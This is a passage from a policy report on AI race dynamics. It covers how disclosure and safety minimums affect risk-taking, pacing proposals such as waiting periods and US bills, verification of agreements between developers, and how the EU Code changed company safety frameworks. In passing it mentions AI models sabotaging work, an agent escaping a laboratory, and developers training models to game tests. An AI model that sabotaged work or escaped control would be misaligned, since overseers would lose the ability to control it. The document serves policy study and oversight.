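| How much a team minds losing (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
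|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The race is always safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. When e, which measures how much teams mind losing, is 1 and μ is 3, making capabilities public doubles the danger from 15% to 30%. But it slightly reduces the danger when e is 0.5 and μ is 1.5. More competitors also make a race with public capabilities more dangerous. With e at 1 and μ at 3, a third team would raise the danger from 30% to 40%.

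A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader skimps on safety if the next team is close behind. As μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) grows, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so making capabilities public becomes more dangerous than keeping them private.

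This result is an argument against transparency if the rules tell rivals how close they are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed one of its assumptions and reached a more favourable view of openness. In their model, the higher score improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If teams A and B have the scores k_A and k_B,

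chance that A wins = exp(m·k_A) / (exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. If m is 0, each team has an equal chance of winning, whatever its score. As m becomes very large, the higher score wins almost every time, and the result is the same as in the earlier model. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader again chooses 0.4, and the rival chooses 0.2.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In an example with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when m, which measures decisiveness, reaches about 6. At that level, a team with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 77% of the time. When a lead matters less than that, a team just behind gains little by cutting safety. Public knowledge then reduces the danger on average, because teams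 that discover they are far apart compete less. After the Second World War, Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Both papers find that ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, that rivals who know they are nearly level are dangerous, and that teams take more risk the more they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues had also noticed that public knowledge can be safer when enmity and μ are both low. The main difference is that public knowledge is safer far more often in the later model, because of luck.

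We can't tell from either paper how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race is probably decisive if the competitors are confident about how research will go. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty fell, the work became faster and more secret. OpenAI has set dates for an automated researcher, which suggests it is fairly confident. But a developer that comes second can still earn billions of dollars, so a small lead may be less decisive than in a race for a weapon.

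The paper's historical cases also support both views. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up competing. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the Americans built faster. By 1961 they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Also in 1957, the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik. The United States was close behind, made its own programme a priority and launched a satellite four months later.

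These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since nobody measured decisiveness or enmity at the time. The missile race is still a good example of how unchecked claims can speed up a race. Reliable information would probably have slowed the Americans, because it would have shown that they were ahead.

European filings should neither slow nor speed the race much, because most go to the AI Office in confidence and rivals can already test each other's released models. A leak would be more serious, because a Model Report contains a developer's plans for the next six months. Public accounts of incidents can also reveal capabilities. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach, its rivals learned that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may have been worth revealing for safety reasons, but in a close race it could also have made its rivals hurry.

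### A safety rule that binds one side

Neither paper considers a legal minimum for safety, but the two-team model is easy to extend to include one. The following calculation keeps Δ at 0.2 and e at 0.5 and assumes that the team with the higher score always wins.

Suppose a law requires both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.3. Because the rival can't go below 0.3, the leader can choose up to 0.5 and still win. If the leader went higher, the rival could win with a safety level above 0.3, which it would prefer to losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%.

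If a law binds only the leader and requires a safety level of 0.5, the rival can win with one just under 0.3. It prefers this because losing to the leader would give it a payoff of only 0.25. The rule therefore raises the chance of disaster to just over 70%, from a lower level without any rule.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
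| At least 0.3 for both | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| At least 0.3 for the rival alone | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| At least 0.3 for the leader alone | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| At least 0.5 for the leader alone | Rival | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| At least 0.8 for the leader alone | Rival | Just under 0.6 | Just over 40% |

The rule for both teams works only because it binds the rival. The leader would have chosen a safety level above 0.3 anyway, and it can be safer once it knows the rival can't go below 0.3. A law that binds only the leader has no effect if it requires 0.4 or less. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it increases the danger. Above 0.6, the outcome is safer than with no rule, but the leader is so slow that the rival can take precautions and still win.

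A foreign market's rule binds only the companies that sell there. If the two closest competitors both sell in Europe, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, a European minimum binds both. If the nearest rival earns nothing in Europe, the minimum binds only the leader. The leader would then get 0.15 by obeying a minimum of 0.5 and losing the race, or 0.4 by leaving Europe and winning. It would leave unless European sales were worth more than a quarter of what it gains from winning safely.

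Most of the EU's present duties probably don't slow a developer enough to cause this problem. A company that already tests its models loses a few days writing up the results. In the model, that is close to setting a low minimum requirement for the leader, which does little harm and has little effect on the race. A duty strict enough to slow the race is more likely to backfire if it doesn't cover the leader's nearest rival.

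### What the models leave out

Both models treat AI development as a single contest and assume, at least at first, that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a company in second place also trains dangerous models, so a foreign rule that improves safety at any large developer could help even if that developer never takes the lead. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, teams became less careful, because each team's precautions partly benefited the other. In the simplest version of their model, if winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and e is 0.5, each team's safety level falls by a quarter.

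Slowing the race is valuable mainly if developers and governments use the time well, because the risk from models already in use builds up in the meantime. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this risk from the risk of training a stronger model, which grows with each gain in capability. If current models carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, the chance of catastrophe over a year would be about 11%. A year's pause in which people kept using those models would then be worthwhile only if it made the next training run safer by more than that.

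The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That is reasonable for human extinction. But a developer might lose much less than the public if its AI system helped someone start an epidemic in a distant country, in which case it would take more risk than the 2013 model predicts.

Competition may also reward safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Disclosure could strengthen this effect, since recruits need to know about a company's precautions to choose it for them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that Anthropic is also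 racing to superintelligence, which leads others to join both races, and that the standard at the "top" is still far too low. Recruits and customers may reward a company for publishing a framework, but they would find it much harder to notice if it shortened a test.

### Proposals to control the pace directly

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that we gain little by learning that a system is unsafe if nobody can stop its development or release. This point applies to all transparency rules. Several proposals in 2026 would create the power to stop either.

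More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* explains that they were not yet asking for a slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow development alone.

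Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The organisers of a November statement criticising the company cited that decision, according to The Next Web. A promise to pause whatever rivals do resembles a strict minimum for the leader alone, so in the models, a company in a close race has a reason to abandon it. That doesn't prove it was Anthropic's reason. The decision was still a loss for safety, because it removed a limit that outsiders could have held the company to.

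By September Amodei was calling for a slower pace across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with the models' capabilities. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. In November he proposed a law that would bar using a much stronger model to help improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after its development. An agency could extend that period substantially.

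Amodei's own company, Anthropic, will wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on developers to balance safety against investors' demands. A related explanation, based on the models, is that rivals can catch up if only Anthropic waits, whereas no company loses its place in the race if all of them must wait. If Anthropic's lead were 90 days, a 14-day delay would use up about a sixth of it.

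Anthropic has also started pre-training its next model six weeks or more later than it had planned. The Straits Times reports that the company used the delay to move staff into security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So companies sometimes give up part of a lead for safety when no law requires it, just as the leader in the model chooses 0.4 when it could choose less.

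Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had suggested in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

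Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The two analyses use the same underlying model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Lifland welcomes the wait but wants a much longer slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days inadequate and argues that developers should stop.

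*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the legal power to block a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the race. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. A federal testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit development inputs such as computing power. Such limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the Act's biggest problem, because most measures would start only after 18 months. However, the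 government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI incidents. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps, after a state visit in September 2026, to set up a hotline with China for reporting them. After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Neither the hotline nor the military agreement would slow the training of a new model.

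| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on pace | Whose authority it needs | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Prepares tools for a possible slowdown | The US government and its partners | A request |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Delays the use of a new model in building the next | A state that can inspect and penalise developers | A proposal; Anthropic is trying 14 days |
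| FRONTIER Act | Lets officials block dangerous models | United States | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Makes release depend on approval | United States | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Allows limits on the growth of capabilities | United States | Discussion draft |
| US–China talks | Open a channel for incidents; no limit on training | Both frontier states | Hotline announced |

A company can adopt a waiting period by itself, but nearly everything else in the table needs the authority of a frontier state. The United States has already shown that it can delay a release. Besides imposing the export control on Anthropic, officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune.

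The EU could try to make a waiting period a condition of sale, but it would need a legal basis for controlling research in California. Based on the figures in the earlier example, a developer would leave Europe rather than accept a worldwide delay of more than about ten weeks, so it would leave if the waiting period delayed its sales by 90 days.

### Reports as a basis for an agreement

Disclosure may still help slow the race, because rivals can't safely agree to slow down unless each can check the other. Suppose both teams in the two-team example promise full safety. The leader would win with a payoff of 1, and the rival would get 0.5. If the rival secretly broke the promise, it could win with a safety level just under 0.8. If the leader discovered this in time, both would return to the original race, in which the rival gets 0.2 instead of 0.5.

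Let p be the chance that the leader finds out in time. The rival keeps its promise if

0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p ≤ 0.5, or p ≥ 0.5

In this example, if the leader has at least a 50% chance of discovering cheating in time, the agreement holds and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero. The real benefit would be smaller, since no developer knows how to guarantee a safe model. But modest improvements in checking could matter a lot, because raising the chance of discovery from 40% to 50% keeps the agreement from collapsing.

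Foreign reporting and testing could help build the ability to verify an agreement between developers. A 60-day wait between the end of training and a model's first use in research can be verified only if somebody knows both dates. Model Reports already provide some of this information, since they describe how a company has used a model to build others. Outside evaluators are also learning how to work with unreleased models without exposing trade secrets. An agreement could use the same records and evaluators.

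Confidentiality might be an advantage. The danger in the race models comes from learning how capable a rival is, but an agreement only requires knowing whether the rival has kept its word. The AI Office could inspect both companies' records and tell each that the other had waited 60 days, without revealing how good either model was. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can obstruct trust and make agreements harder to reach. A trusted inspector could reduce that problem without publishing the models' capabilities.

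The AI Office can't do this with its present reports alone. By the time a Model Report arrives, a company that broke a waiting period could have been using the model in research for months. The chance p in the calculation includes only cheating that someone discovers in time to respond.

Computing power is easier to measure than a company's intentions, but it doesn't fully show what the company is doing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains that a developer uses the same chips to serve customers, improve capabilities and study safety. An inspector who counted 100,000 busy chips would need more evidence, such as records of the jobs running on them, to tell whether the company had paused capability research. Embedded evaluators could look at those records, but the AI Office could seek them only where it had a legal basis.

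The office would also need permission to share what it learned, because the Act provides for exchanging confidential information with foreign authorities but not with rival companies. Developers that wanted an agreement could consent to the office stating simply that they had complied. That would be easier to arrange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which already answer the office's questions, than between either of them and a Chinese competitor.

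The AI Act formally covers Chinese developers that supply models in the EU, including those that publish their weights, but none has signed the Code. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received its August information requests, so the public can't tell whether any were Chinese.

The EU's leverage also varies between Chinese companies. Alibaba owns the shopping site AliExpress, which sells in Europe and has already faced an EU investigation under the Digital Services Act. Alibaba would therefore have reason to take a large fine or a dispute with the Commission seriously. A start-up that earns nothing in Europe could ignore both. The EU may be able to question some Chinese developers about models on sale, but it has little chance of checking what they train at home.

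A European rule is therefore weakest against the race between countries. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries would have to coordinate. Amodei also wants coordination with China, along with continued export controls, but has more confidence in what developers and the US government can do by themselves.

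An agreement may be more feasible than the word "race" suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile or weak laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, which gives both a reason to comply. Under a similar pact on AI, the United States might share medical advances if China held back from automated AI research. American officials would still need to know what was happening in Chinese data centres.

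The hotline could be a modest start. China and the EU both required incident reporting for general-purpose AI before the United States did, so Chinese officials may already collect some of the information they would share on it. If Beijing reported that an agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and American or European investigators found the same traces on their own servers, Beijing's next report would be easier to believe. European incident reports could help with that comparison if developers had noticed the incidents and the Commission shared the reports.

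## What disclosure and testing duties have changed in practice

Filing a report makes a model safer only if someone makes a different decision because of it. Staff who have to describe their safety work may discover that some of it was never done. Outsiders may find faults in what a company publishes. Employees and courts may hold managers to their promises, and other governments may copy the reporting duty into laws that reach further than the EU's.

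### Responsibility inside the company

In Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice, signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement that counts as sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the company's risk management works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

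Such an arrangement could change a decision. Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer that acts when its model scores 80 on a virology test, gets a 78. If the head of research alone decides whether to launch, and has a deadline, she will probably accept the result. A chief risk officer with no products to launch could have the test repeated with better tools. If the model then scored 84, Birch would have to add safeguards. The same officer could also question a training run or an internal use that no customer sees.

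Few companies had written down anything like this when the duties began. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

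These gaps should be among the easiest to close, since banks and airlines already know how to organise risk management. A company that copied each peer's best governance practice would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company would still get zero for a good internal auditor that its framework doesn't mention.

The gaps were still visible in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. At OpenAI, company leaders could override the internal safety advisory group. Both companies had signed the Code. They may have told the AI Office more than they told the public, and the index's evidence ended on 3 June, two months before the Commission could impose fines. Still, in almost a year the Code had not led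 either company to show publicly that someone independent of its products could stop a release.

### Changes to safety frameworks

Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them over time, but they can compare safety frameworks, which several developers published before the Code existed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if, for example, it altered when a commitment applies or how strongly it binds the company. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The frameworks still grew longer because the companies added 173 new commitments.

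Before August 2025, when the EU's duties began, 78 of the 90 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu counted (87%) weakened them. From August 2025 onwards, 152 of 216 did (70%). The rules may have slowed the loosening, but the comparison is weak because the earlier figure comes almost entirely from one revision each by Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies were already weakening their commitments before the duties applied, which counts against the idea that regulation caused the loosening.

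The most serious loss is in developers' commitments to pause training. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model became capable enough to need its stronger security standard before that standard was in place. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay development only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight developers with conditions for halting development. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of those eight (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

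The Code could matter most here. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have still promised the AI Office that they will continue development only if the risks are acceptable, however close their rivals are. Leaving the Code is harder than withdrawing a pledge from a company's own website. But each company decides what "acceptable" means, so this promise is much less specific than the one Anthropic dropped.

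Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four mandatory risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) treats this as evidence that the Code affected what companies disclose. The same revision made the warning level for AI that speeds up AI research less precise. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the new text refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This makes it harder for anyone to say that a model has reached the level.

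xAI's revision of June 2026 is even closer to the Code's language. Its previous framework accepted a model for release if it was dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. That was a lenient limit, but an outsider could check it. The new version drops the number and refers to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, which is almost the wording of Measure 4.1. The Code requires measurable tiers, so the AI Office would have good grounds to ask xAI what its criteria are.

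A legal minimum can also lower a company's own standard. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying this aligned with "regulatory obligations" that it did not name. The Code requires an assessment every twelve months.

Readers who rely on a company's own account of a revision will miss much of this. Zhu found that companies did not clearly identify 64% of material changes in these accounts, and gave no hint of 30%. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The exact figures are uncertain because one person coded the changes with help from AI models, and the coders often disagreed about what counted as a partial mention. Other AI models coded a sample, with similar overall results.

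The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, but a company can satisfy that with a vague sentence. The AI Office can learn more than the public by comparing the full texts line by line. Zhu suggests requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. This would take companies very little effort and would help officials notice when a company raises a limit that its next model is about to reach.

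### Companies that signed and companies that refused

If signing the Code changed behaviour, signatories should have improved more than other companies. Two sets of ratings allow a rough comparison. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

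| Developer | Position on the Code | Transparency score, 2025 (out of 100) | Overall safety score, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | 46 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | 35 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google | Signed in full | 41 | 2.01 | C |
| Mistral | Signed in full | 18 | 0.33 | F |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 14 | 0.65 | D |
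| Meta | Refused | 31 | 1.32 | C− |

Signatories scored an average of 11.2 points higher on transparency than non-signatories, counting xAI as a signatory. But the comparison covers only 13 companies, so one or two can change the gap substantially. Excluding IBM, which signed and scored 95, reduces it to about 4 points. Also excluding AI21 Labs, the most transparent non-signatory, raises it back to about 12.

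Wan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the Code either. They finished most of their scoring within weeks of its publication and believe it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also helped write the Code, so he had no obvious reason to play down its influence. The 2025 scores are best used as a baseline. Scores were already falling. The average dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies, but Meta's score also fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35.

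Safety ratings moved in the opposite direction from what we would expect if signing the Code had a strong effect. In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, Meta, which refused the Code, had risen to fourth, and xAI had fallen to seventh. Meta also added 57 commitments in its 2026 framework, far more than any other company in Zhu's study. However, the framework now allows Meta to release a high-risk model with safeguards, whereas the earlier version called for not releasing it.

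The AI Act and California's law bind Meta even though it didn't sign the Code, so its progress doesn't show that the European rules had no effect. Comparing Meta with the signatories offers some evidence about the value of signing, but very little about the value of the law. The Future of Life Institute's ratings also favour signatories slightly, because signing the Code is one of the 37 indicators.

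Mistral's case shows how little the public can learn from a company's signature. Mistral signed everything but ranked last, partly because it has published no safety framework. It may have sent one to the AI Office, or it may have no model in the class that requires one, but only the company and officials know.

### Critics, employees and courts

Outside criticism can make companies disclose more. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their first scores, the companies clarified or updated an average of 19 answers each, and their scores rose by about 10 points. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had. A year later, Anthropic had done so. The advice was at most one cause, because the Code also recommends publishing such a policy and California had meanwhile passed a law protecting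 employees who report dangers.

Critics have had less success with more demanding changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found companies' practices below the Code's standard on independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. The July 2026 edition found most of the same faults and reported that OpenAI's external tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. Publishing a policy takes a lawyer a few days, while testing a model before staff use it could delay research by weeks.

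Employees can see problems that outside critics can't. Suppose an engineer learns that her company skipped a test for sabotage before it let a model edit training code. If the company's framework promises that test, she can tell the AI Office which commitment the company broke, and officials can ask for the results. Without that promise, her complaint is one opinion against her manager's. This works for training and internal use as well as for products, and it may be the most valuable thing a framework does.

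The Code gives staff who inform the authorities weaker protection than early summaries implied. It mentions not retaliating against them only as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside others such as staff surveys. An engineer in San Francisco who was fired for doing so would probably get more help from California's law than from any European rule.

Company whistleblowing policies are uneven too. Of the nine companies in the July 2026 ratings, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on parts of how reports are handled, such as investigation standards. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Employees are unlikely to use a new reporting channel in Brussels if they expect to be sued for it.

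Courts could also enforce a framework. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important steps, including a pause in development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break. A law that punishes companies for breaking their commitments, but doesn't require those commitments to be specific, gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

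Someone also has to check whether a company followed its commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited, partly because there were no standardised external audits. Auditors would need to see a company's records of tests and decisions. The AI Office can already request these records, and an official who did so after a worrying launch could learn more about the company's compliance than anyone could from its published framework.

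### Whether other governments copied the Code

A foreign rule could affect internal deployment indirectly if it inspired a law where developers work. California's SB 53 is the obvious candidate, because it covers internal use and became law less than three months after the EU published the Code.

There is little evidence that the transparency duties in California's SB 53 came from Europe. In August 2024, before the first draft of the Code appeared, the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, presented SB 53's transparency duties as based on that group's report. The law's findings also mention industry practice. As quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of rules and examples of compliance, they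 state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough.

The Code and SB 53 may resemble each other because both drew on those voluntary frameworks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and twelve companies later did. People could still have brought ideas from the EU to California. Bommasani, for example, worked on both the Code and the California experts' report. That makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show that California would have written a weaker law without the EU.

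New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final Code, and later changes brought it closer to California's law. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, too early to have been modeled on the final Code but not on the AI Act, which the EU had adopted that year. Like the EU, South Korea requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the one in the American state laws, so Korean officials probably borrowed from both the EU and the United States. Japan chose not to copy any of the binding duties.

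The EU may also have reduced opposition to similar laws by making them cheaper to comply with. Suppose a developer would spend $5 million a year to comply with California's law alone. If it already does most of the same work to comply with EU rules, California's law adds only $1 million, and the developer has less reason to lobby against the bill. This effect would not appear in drafting records. California's law could likewise make the Code cheaper to follow.

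California's influence is easier to see in at least one company's documents. In a separate compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. According to Zhu, this promise follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. Anthropic adds a changelog, which the law doesn't require, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

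Europe is more likely to have influenced Australia's planned law, which the government announced 16 months after the Code. The planned duties resemble the EU's, but some also resemble California's, and the June intrusion gave Australian officials their own reason to act. If Australia applies its standards to development, it could ask about internal models more directly than the EU does, though it would still be a small foreign market.

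### Disclosure in other industries

Research on older disclosure laws helps explain these mixed results. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the letter grade from their hygiene inspection in the window. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The second finding has not held up well. Daniel Ho and colleagues later showed that a large salmonella outbreak had pushed up admissions across southern California shortly before the grades arrived. Admissions fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants probably became cleaner, or at least better at passing inspections, but it is doubtful that the grades prevented much illness. AI disclosure rules could likewise prevent little harm if developers learned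 to score well on the tests whose results officials read.

The US Toxics Release Inventory has a stronger record. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade. Shares in many of the polluting companies fell when the government published the first figures, and the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. Other pollution laws were also becoming stricter, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the inventory. Factories also estimated their own releases, and readings from air monitors didn't always confirm the large reductions that factories reported.

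The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails. Most people don't read the documents, can't understand them or don't use them when they decide. Lawmakers keep requiring more because disclosure costs the government little and avoids harder political fights. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about consumers, such as a borrower with a pile of mortgage forms. A Model Report goes to officials whose job is to read it, so this objection applies less to the EU's filings than to the frameworks that companies publish.

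Disclosure seems to work best when the measure is simple, the reader can act on it and someone independent checks it. The EU's rules for frontier AI only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Restaurant grades | Toxics inventory | EU rules for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple measure | One letter | Weight of each chemical | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
| Reader who can act | Customers | Investors, neighbours, regulators | The AI Office; the public sees little |
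| Independent check | Inspectors | Weak | External tests before sale; little routine checking of training or internal use |

The biggest problem is that there is no simple, agreed way to measure how close a model is to helping someone make a dangerous virus. The AI Office could ask every developer to run some of the same tests. It would then at least know which company's model was more capable, and which company had accepted a higher limit. It would have to keep the questions secret and replace them often, since a company could train its model on any test it had seen.

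Regulators of frontier AI also have no equivalent of the hospital figures that Ho and colleagues used to check the restaurant grades. This is because the AI rules aim to prevent events that may happen only once, whereas food poisoning happens every week. Records of near misses are the closest substitute, which is another reason to make companies report them.

### What disclosure rules may displace

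Even if disclosure helps a little, it could do harm by displacing something better. An expert who spends a month checking a Model Report can't spend that month designing a test for sabotage. Politicians who have passed a transparency law may feel they have dealt with AI, and a long safety framework may reassure the public. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their models as safer than others even though the models differ little on the largest risks.

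The present rules' influence on later laws could matter more than their direct effect. Suppose the rules cut the risk of catastrophe by 1%, and a law that let officials stop a dangerous training run would cut it by 30%. If the rules made that law four percentage points less likely, they would do more harm than good, since 4% of 30% is 1.2%. If they made it four points more likely, their total benefit would be more than twice their direct effect.

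California's history suggests that disclosure laws are more often a fallback from stronger regulation than an obstacle to it. The legislature tried a stronger law first, and turned to SB 53 only after the governor vetoed it. State disclosure laws also didn't prevent members of Congress from proposing in 2026 that officials be able to block dangerous models. The summer's break-ins probably did more to prompt those bills than any company's filing. But sponsors of a stronger law can now point to specific failures of the weaker ones, such as incidents that no developer had to report.

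Stronger rules would also need much of the capacity that regulators are building under the present ones. To enforce a 60-day wait before a model's first use in research, a government would need inspectors who understand training records, secure rooms for testing unreleased models, and legal procedures for getting into a company. The AI Office had almost none of this in 2024. If Congress passed a licensing law next year, the United States would face the same shortage of people, and officials with two years' experience of questioning developers would be valuable in both the United States and Europe.

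This reply works only if officials practice the skills that a stronger regime would use. They learn much more from testing a model for sabotage, or tracing how a company decided to continue a training run, than from just checking that a company has filled in every heading of a form. The office could also reduce false comfort by publishing, without naming companies, how many developers have a risk officer who is not responsible for launching products, how many raised a limit in the past year, and how many used a model internally before anyone independent had tested it.
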